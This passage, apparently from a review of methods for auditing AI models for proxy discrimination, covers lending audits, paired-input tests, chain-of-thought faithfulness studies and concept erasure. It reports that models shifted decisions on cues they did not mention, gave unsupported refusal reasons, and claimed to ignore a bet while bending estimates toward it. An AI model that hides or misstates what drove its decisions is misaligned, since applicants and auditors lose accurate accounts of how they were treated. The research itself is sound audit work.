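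For text, Sharma suggests running a classifier on each message before a language model receives it, and rewriting any message that reveals the writer's group, for example by changing its dialect. Researchers have not yet thoroughly tested whether the rewriting preserves each message's meaning.

### The audit of Upstart

Upstart's lending model had an unusually public screening. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center complained that the model's use of data about borrowers' education could disadvantage communities of colour. Upstart and the two groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the firm reports training classifiers to predict applicants' race and national origin from all of the model's inputs. Guessing at random in proportion to group size gave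 an F1 score of 0.434. The two main classifiers scored 0.495 and 0.480, an improvement the firm considered too small to matter.

The firm had planned a further test for any input that scored high enough, but none did. It would have retrained the lending model on White applicants alone, with and without the input, and then done the same with non-White applicants. An input that improved predictions only by revealing whether someone was White should not improve them within either group.

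Even so, Relman Colfax did not rule out proxies. Upstart's model can combine inputs internally, and the firm's classifiers could not show whether any of those combinations were proxies for race. The firm suggested that Upstart weigh this risk against the benefits of using a model that is so hard to interpret.

By the end of the monitorship, Relman Colfax had found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but it had found disparities in approvals for Black applicants. Relman Colfax (2024) also identified an alternative model that would probably have been workable and caused fewer of these disparities. An input screen can therefore find no close proxies even when outcomes are unequal.

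### Guessed group labels

The classifiers' low scores at Upstart may partly reflect inaccurate race labels. Lenders rarely know applicants' race, so Relman Colfax used a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It uses a person's surname and the racial makeup of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. If many of these estimates are wrong, even a classifier that identified everyone's race correctly would appear to make mistakes.

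Wrong guesses can also hide a proxy from Sharma's test. Suppose a group is half the population, and the method gives every member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region where 95% of people are members will then appear to have a share of only

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86,

and will pass a test with a threshold of 0.95. Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold to 0.86, after measuring the method's accuracy on a sample of people whose group is known.

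This correction works only if the guessed labels are equally accurate in every region of the input, and Sharma warns that it fails for postcodes. The auditor would be comparing postcodes with labels calculated partly from addresses, so some association is built in. Surnames have the same problem. Guessed labels are therefore least useful for testing these two proxies, which are among those lenders have worried about longest.

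### Searching the model for proxy use

The methods described so far measure proxy capacity, but Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, proposed a way to search for proxy use. They treat a trained model as a program made up of smaller calculations. The program uses a proxy if the result of one of these calculations is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the final output.

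They measure association between a result *X* and an attribute *Z* with

1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*),

where *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. To measure influence, they run the program for one person but replace the result of the calculation with the result for another person chosen at random. The influence is how often this changes the decision.

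Their main example is a bank that serves four postcodes, two mostly White and two mostly Black. Suppose its program accepts applicants from one White and one Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs, and rejects the rest. The postcode affects every decision, but the program uses it only to check whether an applicant lives in one of the two suburbs, which has nothing to do with race. An input screen would still flag the postcode.

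Suppose the bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants without being caught. In the White postcodes, it accepts only people who are keen to borrow. In the Black postcodes, it accepts only people who are not keen and probably won't take the loan. If half of each group is keen, the bank accepts half of each group, so comparing acceptance rates shows no difference. But the program contains the question "is this a Black postcode?". If the postcodes separate the groups perfectly, the association between the answer and race is 1. If half the applicants live in each kind of postcode, swapping in a random person's answer changes the decision half the time, so the answer's influence on the decision is 0.5.

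The search goes through every calculation in the program, including different groupings of the terms in a sum, and lists those that exceed chosen thresholds for both association and influence. A person then decides whether each one is justified. To repair the model, the software replaces an unjustified calculation, or one close to it, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

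Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree (a branching series of questions) that they had trained on the Adult data without the sex column. The search identified the tree's first question, which was about the relationship column, as a proxy for sex. The repair left that question in place and replaced a later one about education with a constant, which made the answer to the first question matter much less. In a tree trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, the question most associated with sex was whether the applicant had a job. The association was only 0.02, and a lender could reasonably defend asking it.

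The method requires access to the program itself. This is hard to avoid, because Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable conditions at once. Suppose a model receives an applicant's race and postcode, and accepts people only if the two don't match. Changing the race can change the decision, so the model uses race. If postcode reveals race perfectly, we can replace the race input with a guess based on postcode, and the model should still count as using race. But the guess always matches the postcode, so the new model rejects everyone and behaves exactly like one that ignores its inputs.

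Two programs can therefore make identical decisions for everyone while only one of them counts as using a proxy. The search can also miss proxies because it checks one calculation at a time. It can overlook many different calculations that each have a weak influence, even if their combined influence is large. A neural network written out as a program of this kind would be too large to search. The method suits decision trees and simple formulas, which are also the easiest models for people to read themselves.

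### What the auditor must already know

Every method in this section requires someone to name the protected attribute first. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* makes this requirement explicit in a logical framework. An auditor starts with background knowledge, which is a set of rules that hold for all real people. An input is a proxy if, in some context, the auditor can deduce the protected attribute from those rules with the input's value but not without it.

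The paper's example uses a German credit dataset that contains no single women seeking a car loan, which gives the rule that a single person seeking a car loan is a man. An applicant called Yahya is approved, and the explanation is a short list of facts about him that guarantee approval. The list does not mention sex, but it includes being single and wanting a car loan, so it can apply only to men.

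The paper proves that there is no proxy unless the background knowledge includes the protected attribute, because nobody can deduce anything about sex, for example, from premises that don't refer to it. An auditor can learn the rules from data, as the paper does, but only if the data include a column for sex.

The rules must also hold without exception, which is difficult in real data. The Adult data list one woman as a husband, so "husband" alone would not prove that someone is a man, and the auditor would have to add a condition that excludes her. But in a small dataset with many columns, plenty of rules hold by accident, and the rule about single people and car loans may be one of them.

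## Changing the input and checking the reasons given

Many auditors can't see inside the model they are checking. A lender that rents a language model over the internet can send it applications and read the answers, but can't search its calculations as Datta and colleagues did. The lender can still change something in an application and see whether the decision changes.

A paired-input test gives a model two versions of the same input that differ in one feature, then compares the decisions, as the dialect study did with its pairs of tweets. Unlike a probe or an input screen, this test can show that decisions depend on the feature, though it doesn't show why.

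### Counting flipped decisions

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 loan applications and writes each one in both formal and casual English. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 915 applications. For 60 applications it approves only the formal version, and for 25 it approves only the casual version. The approval rate is therefore 3.5 percentage points higher for the formal versions.

Some decisions would flip even if tone made no difference, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Random flips should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test therefore ignores the 915 matching pairs and treats the 85 flips as coin tosses. It calculates

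(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 14.4,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00015. In other words, if tone made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about 15 times in 100,000.

That is strong evidence if the auditor tested only tone. But suppose they tested 100 features and none of them mattered. The usual cut-off of 0.05 would still flag five on average, and would have a 99% chance of flagging at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, giving 0.0005 for 100 tests. A split of 60 to 25 is still significant at that cut-off, but a split of 55 to 30, with a p-value of about 0.007, is not.

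McNemar's test can also miss a feature that strongly affects a model's decisions. In the earlier coin-toss example, *P* and *X* reveal the protected attribute only in combination. Suppose a model approves people if *P* and *X* differ. Changing *P* then flips every decision, but half of the flips are from approval to rejection and half are the reverse, so the test detects no effect. An auditor should therefore also compare the total number of flips with the number that occur when the model receives the same input twice.

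### Letting a language model choose the tests

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline for choosing which features to change. It looks for features that shift a language model's decisions without appearing as reasons in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer.

The pipeline first sorts a task's inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model, OpenAI's o3, receives these 30 examples but no decisions, and proposes concepts, such as the applicant's gender, that might influence a decision. For each concept, it writes one instruction for making the concept more prominent and another for doing the reverse. A second model follows these instructions to produce pairs of applications, and a third rejects concepts whose edits change too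 much else. For the loan task, o3 proposed 256 concepts, and 152 remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.

Next, the pipeline runs the model under audit on the original applications. If the model cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the pipeline drops that concept, because its influence would not be hidden. It then runs paired-input tests on the remaining concepts, starting with 200 applications and using more at each stage. It also checks the reasoning in the flipped pairs against the same 30% limit.

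A concept needs stronger evidence to pass before the final stage, because repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm. After a quarter of the applications, for example, the result must be twice as many standard deviations from chance as at the end. The pipeline also drops concepts that have almost no chance of passing. Stopping early for either reason saves about a third of the cost overall. At the end, the pipeline reports the concepts that pass the corrected McNemar's test and that the model rarely cites.

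Arcuschin and colleagues call these "unverbalized biases", but they use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. A model that favoured applicants with low debts and never mentioned debt would have an unverbalized bias. The user of the pipeline has to judge which shifts are objectionable.

### What the pipeline found

The researchers tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The pipeline reported 52 shifts, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some of these shifts come from different tests of the same idea, such as changing a candidate's pronouns and changing their first name.

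| Task | What the models favoured | Models affected, out of seven | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Fluency in Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
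| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

In the largest loan result, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model's reasoning treated the income as implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Neither explanation looks odd on its own, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them. Across the pairs where changing the ethnicity changed the decision, the model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of its responses.

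Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had already found the gender and race shifts by hand, using the same résumés. In the new study, every gender or race shift favoured women or minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for prejudice against these groups, but they had no direct evidence for this.

The less expected findings concerned Spanish, good English and formal writing. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish for a technical job that didn't require it. To see whether models valued languages in general, the researchers added French, German or Mandarin to résumés. In the four models they tested, Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by at most 2.5 in the others. This hints that Spanish worked partly as a proxy for ethnicity. The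 evidence is weak because each test used only 200 pairs, none of the results passed the corrected cut-off, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

A model may disclose an influence in one task but not in another. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, far more than any shift in the table. The pipeline didn't report this as hidden, because the model cited English in 79% of its responses. Most influences that the pipeline detected were disclosed in this way. In the loan task, 99 concepts had a statistically significant effect on QwQ-32B, and the pipeline filtered out 96 of them because the model cited them.

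The researchers also tested the pipeline by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed the model to favour certain applicants and either hide this or state it openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. However, all the planted biases involved concepts the pipeline had already proposed, so the test doesn't measure how often it fails to propose the right one.

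A feature can also affect decisions without appearing in the pipeline's report. In one check, the researchers generated new pairs for nine hiring concepts and ran them on Gemma 3 12B without the usual filters. The four concepts that the pipeline had reported in earlier runs shifted decisions by an average of 1.6 points, while the five it had not reported, including willingness to relocate, shifted them by an average of 2.0 points. Arcuschin and colleagues say the reported shifts should be read as lower bounds, because the strict tests exclude borderline results. But a strict cut-off also favours estimates that are too high by chance, so some of the reported shifts are probably too large.

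### The reasons for refusing a mortgage

The pipeline checks only whether a model's reasoning cites a concept, but the reasons a model gives can also differ between groups. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mortgage applications that American lenders refused in 2023.

The researchers chose loan applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. For each one, they found a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. They then made a second version of the application, changing only the neighbourhood's income level and percentage of minority residents. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. This produced 8,373 pairs from five states. Four small language models approved or refused each application, and chose from the nine standard reasons that American lenders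 report when they refused one.

Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version of an application more often. The gap averaged 12 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, about 9 for a version of Llama trained further on finance, and 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

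The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had an average gap of only 0.6 points and would have passed most audits of its decisions. But when it refused both versions of an application, it gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it chose "Other" in 51.3% of these refusals, compared with 7.7% for mostly White ones. An applicant told that their debts are too high can pay some off before applying again, but "Other" gives them nothing to fix or dispute.

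Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit information. Llama-3.1-8B more often cited collateral, the property that secures the loan, for these neighbourhoods. Both versions of the application had the same ratio of loan to property value, which was the only direct information about collateral.

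Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the model then cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods. Telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1 points. A general instruction to avoid discrimination raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points and made it choose "Other" more often for minority neighbourhoods in every state and for every group.

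The application included the neighbourhood's minority share, so this was not a hidden proxy. The experiment left out credit scores and savings, which real lenders use, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They also sent every prompt in a different format from the one used in training, which could have weakened the fairness instructions. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what larger models would do. But the results do show that an audit of approvals alone can miss unequal treatment.

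### When cues for the same group disagree

Arcuschin and colleagues found that models favoured Black applicants, while the dialect study found that models judged people more harshly for writing in African American English. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the choice of cue may also explain some of the disagreement.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue directly in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They took questions that people might ask a chatbot about whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether something was illegal. The right answers didn't depend on race or gender. To these questions they added a first name, an earlier conversation with someone from a particular demographic group, or a plain statement of the user's identity, such as being a Black man. For race,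 they also translated the questions into African American English.

The tests covered Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 on the three topics, for nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of the nine, the model appeared to favour Black users when judged by one cue and White users when judged by another, and the difference was too large to be chance. Cues for gender conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine. Overall, an auditor who relied on one cue would have reached the opposite conclusion from the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

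The majority may be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement, not error. Many of the differences between groups were also small. When the researchers used the same kind of cue for Black and White users, the answers shifted in very similar ways from question to question, with a correlation of about 0.98. When they used different kinds of cue for users of the same race, the correlation was only about 0.66. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it was meant to signal.

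One reason is that a cue may not suggest the intended group to the model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of a user meant to be Black, it answered "Black" 99% of the time if the prompt stated the user's race. When the cue was a name, it did so 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. The rate was about 10% for dialect and under 2% for an earlier conversation.

Cues also change other features of the prompt. An earlier conversation makes it longer and introduces new topics, while a change of dialect alters the question's grammar and vocabulary. A standard measure of reading difficulty helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. OLMo2-7B never predicted that someone writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. Language can therefore act as a proxy for race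 even if the model does not name a race when prompted.

How often a model guesses people's traits is also a poor measure of proxy use because a model that is cautious about answering that question may still depend on the same associations in its other decisions. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to guess traits such as the gender and race of people who had asked neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 almost always guessed, while GPT-5 almost always declined.

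Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues, reporting each cue's result separately, and checking what else each cue changes. More realistic cues tend to change more things at once. A label that states someone's race changes little else, but few people describe themselves that way in a loan application.

### What an edit cannot isolate

The pipeline's edits have the same problem. In one pair, the casual version of a loan application said the applicant wanted a holiday to relax and have fun. The formal version said the holiday would let the applicant's family recharge and make memories. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, but the edit had also added a mention of family. Some edits that added Spanish to a résumé also added experience in bilingual teaching or translation.

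Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some flawed edits get past their quality check. They reply that the check removed 42% of the concepts it examined, and that such mistakes are unlikely to explain results that recur across thousands of inputs, several datasets and models from different companies. This is a good argument for the gender and race results, which recurred in all three tasks, but it is less convincing for the results on Spanish and formal writing, which did not recur when the researchers tested them on other tasks.

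A more basic limitation is that the pipeline can test only what o3 proposes, and o3 can propose only what it can put into words. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this limitation inherent in any automated method of generating ideas. They note that experts can add suggestions and that future versions could refine the list over several rounds. Both would make the list longer, but a person or a language model would still have to be able to describe each item.

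This matters most for the hidden proxies in medical images. To run a paired-input test for race on a chest X-ray, an auditor would need to change whatever reveals race and leave the rest of the image alone, but nobody knows what to change. Blurring the image or covering part of it also removes medical information, so a changed diagnosis would not show that the model had used race. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that their approach could extend to less structured tasks by replacing the yes-or-no decision with another measurement of the output, but that wouldn't make the input easier to edit.

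Proxies made of many weak cues are also hard to find by changing one cue at a time. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the smallest shift they could reliably detect with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs is 4 or 5 points. Suppose a model infers a trait from twenty features of someone's writing, and changing any one of them shifts approvals by half a point. By the same calculation, detecting that shift would take roughly 150,000 pairs. The auditor could change all twenty features together, but would first have to identify them.

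### How often the reasoning leaves out the cause

If models' explanations reliably included what influenced their answers, auditors could find proxies by reading them. Researchers often test whether the explanations are reliable by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint.

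In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on twelve freely downloadable reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method mattered more than its size. The figures also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement, since three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 13 points.

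How much an auditor can detect also depends on which text they can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 33%. Someone who saw only the answer, as applicants and customers usually do, would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

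Other models leave the hint out of their reasoning altogether. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looked at 109 chains of thought from cases where versions of two older models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, gave in to a user's wrong suggestion on a factual question. A keyword search flagged two as possibly mentioning the suggestion, but the researchers read both and found that neither did.

Recent models often ignore planted hints, which makes these tests less informative. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for influences that come from a model's own preferences. One test asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. A paired version swapped the two causes. In both versions, the user asked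 for the most accurate estimate.

An unaffected model's estimates should fall on the side that helps the good cause half the time. Those from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. Gemini's reasoning often contained explicit references to aiming for the good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached the favourable side, while repeatedly stating that they were ignoring the bet. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for most commercial models. The full reasoning was available for Claude Opus 4.8, and it almost never contained any acknowledgement of the influence.

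Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank companies, since they developed most of the tests on Claude models. The bet is also artificial and visible to anyone who reads the prompt. But the results expose a weakness in the pipeline, which counts a concept as cited even if the model dismisses it as "not a factor". The pipeline would therefore find no unverbalized racial bias in a model that based its decisions on race but always denied this in its reasoning. This may partly explain why the pipeline found so little in Grok 4.1 Fast, which often noted applicants' demographics and sometimes called them irrelevant.

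In real use, a proxy is usually less obvious than a hint or a bet, because the model has to infer something from it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared obvious and less obvious cues in 15 models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked the models for views on questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and supplied information about the user. This was either a summary stating that the user was, for instance, conservative, or raw material that suggested the same thing, such as emails or a browsing history.

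In a separate test, eleven of the models were asked to identify the preference from the material, and each identified it correctly more than 80% of the time. In the main test, the answers followed the user's preference about half the time. When they did, all 15 models were less likely to state that they were adapting to the user if they had to infer the preference from raw material. They were also less likely to state it if the information came from a tool, such as a program that retrieves emails, than if it was in the user's message.

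The researchers then gave a second language model the conversations and asked it to detect which answers had been adapted to the user's preference. It achieved an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73, mostly from the conversation and the final answer. Adding the chain of thought raised the AUC by no more than 0.02, and when the information came from a tool, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

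## Finding and removing a known attribute inside the model

An auditor who has a copy of a model can examine its activations directly instead of relying on its explanations. They can test whether the activations contain information about a protected attribute, then alter them and see whether the decision changes. As with input screens, they need to know which attribute to look for and have examples labeled with it.

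### Training a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that reads X-rays encodes patients' sex. They run several thousand X-rays through the model and save the activations from one layer, leaving the model's own weights alone. They then train a probe to predict sex from the saved activations, usually by logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total *s* into a probability:

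*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

If activations had only two numbers, the weights might be 1 and 0 and the constant −3. A patient with the activation (4.5, 1) would get a total of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82 of being a man. Real activations often have 768 numbers or more. With that many weights, a probe can perfectly separate two random groups of 100 patients, so the auditor has to test it on patients outside its training data.

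A probe of this kind measures proxy capacity, not proxy use. It is linear, so it can only weight the numbers and add them up. If it does well on new patients, a simple classifier can recover the attribute from that layer. If it does badly, a more flexible classifier might still succeed.

Researchers can also compare a probe's accuracy with that of people. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a probe trained to predict sex, age and race from the second-to-last layer of a chest X-ray model. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience tried to identify the same traits in the same 480 X-rays, and the probe was more accurate than they were. The original studies of race in X-rays had not included this comparison.

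### Erasing a direction

An auditor can test whether a model uses an attribute by removing it from the activations and running the rest of the model as usual. The simplest method starts from the average activation of each group. Suppose the average is (5, 0) for men and (1, 0) for women. The difference is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length gives *u* = (1, 0), a direction of length 1 that points from the women's average to the men's.

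For any activation *v*, the quantity ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along that direction. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The men's average lies at 5 and the women's at 1, so the midpoint *b* is 3. The edited activation is

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

For *v* = (4.5, 1), ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is 4.5, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × (1, 0) and leaves (3, 1). The probe described above would now give this patient a probability of 0.5. The edit also changes every other patient's first number to 3 and keeps their second number the same.

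The auditor could instead set the component to zero, which would give (0, 1). That hides the attribute equally well, but neither group normally has activations near zero, and later layers may not process them correctly. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that zeroing left some language models unable to give valid answers. They used the midpoint instead, a method called affine concept editing.

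### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this kind of erasure leaves linear classifiers unable to learn anything about an attribute if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. Part of the reason is that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so groups with the same average activation also get the same average score. Under any convex measure of error, including the one used in logistic regression, a linear classifier then can't do better than giving everyone the same score.

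Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The midpoint edit also makes the averages equal in the example, but it gives everyone the same first number, which removes differences that have nothing to do with sex. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the first number tends to rise by 0.5 when the second rises by 1. LEACE would replace the first number with the best guess based on the second. For the patient at (4.5, 1), that guess is 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so the result is (3.5, 1). The guesses have the same average for men and women because the second number does.

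The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit LEACE. For example, if half of the men have an activation of 2, the other half have 4, and all the women have 3, then both sexes average 3. A linear probe fitted to these activations would give everyone the same score, but a nonlinear classifier that labeled 3 as female and anything else as male would identify everyone's sex correctly.

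Belrose and colleagues conjecture that extending the guarantee to every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Earlier methods that hid an attribute from one kind of nonlinear classifier often failed to hide it from others.

The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. After they erased gender from BERT's final layer, linear classifiers could predict it no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, but rose to 15.8 points when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations. A classifier can therefore treat women and men in the same profession differently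 even when no linear probe can tell women from men overall.

Erasing an attribute can also show how much a model relies on it. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. With an older erasure method, the error rose to 3.24, probably because that method also damaged other information. An auditor who used the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

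In BERT, probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers, but erasing that information had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Even within a single model, the layer that encodes something most clearly may not be the one where it matters most.

### Hiring decisions that instructions could not fix

Karvonen and Marks applied affine editing to language models that screen job candidates. They took 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They also tested four instructions telling the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, these instructions made interview rates nearly equal across these groups.

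The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the praise of diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that this language did not cause them.

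Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose to interview Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

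In another test, the researchers removed names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White. Even without names, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. This result alone doesn't show that the models used college as a proxy for race, because colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach.

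The editing experiment provides better evidence. Karvonen and Marks calculated directions for race and gender from an unrelated set of invented scenarios in which names and pronouns signalled both traits. They then applied the midpoint edit at every layer and every word of the résumé prompts. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5 points, including in the college test. Because the race direction came from data unrelated to these four colleges, the edit's success in that test suggests that the models' preference depended on information about race.

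The edit had only small side effects in most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models were already fair, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

These results are about decisions and don't imply that the models no longer encoded race. Karvonen and Marks divided each number in the difference between group averages by its standard deviation before setting the direction's length to 1. This reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models but tilted the direction away from the line between the averages. The LEACE theorem implies that an edit along a tilted direction generally leaves some information that a linear probe could read. Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to neutralize the attributes' influence on decisions,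 not remove every trace of them. They tested only Black and White candidates, men and women, and prompts that usually had no detailed job description. They could edit only the four models whose weights are public.

### Finding the trace of an indirect cue

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect of indirect cues in ordinary conversation. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained hints about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or slang, and the other contained neutral filler. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs for each of nine demographic groups.

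For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's activation in the neutral conversation from its activation in the conversation with cues. In many cases, larger differences went with larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations as high as 0.87. Cues for a White user did not significantly change the recommendations in any model, and the correlations for those cues were at most 0.34.

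The activations may reflect the subject of the conversation more than any guess about the user. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families simply because the topic came up. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

They then tried to remove one kind of cue from conversations that contained two, such as race and age. They averaged the activation differences for each attribute, took out the part that overlapped with the other attribute, and applied the edit

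*v*′ = *v* − *α*⟨*v*, *u*⟩*u*.

When *α* is 1, this sets the component along *u* to zero. The researchers raised *α* as high as 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. Some of their strongest results therefore come from reversing the component rather than removing it. Scores on MMLU stayed within 0.6 points of normal when *α* was 1, and fell by up to 2.8 points when it was 5.

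The outcome depended heavily on the model. In Mistral-7B, removing gender reduced the share of films associated with the user's gender by 16.9 percentage points and barely changed the share associated with race. Removing age from the same model reduced the share of age-related films by 2.4 points but raised the share of gender-related films by 2.7. In Llama-3-8B, an attempt to remove age barely changed the share of age-related films but reduced the share of gender-related films by 2.8 points. In Qwen3-8B, the shares of race-related and age-related films both fell, by 13.0 and 10.4 points respectively.

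Of 18 attempts across three models, seven significantly reduced the intended kind of film, and only three of those left the other kind unchanged. An auditor who edits one attribute should therefore also measure the effect on other attributes. The edit was still often more effective than telling the model to ignore demographics. In Qwen3-8B, it changed the recommendations up to nine times as much as the instruction did.

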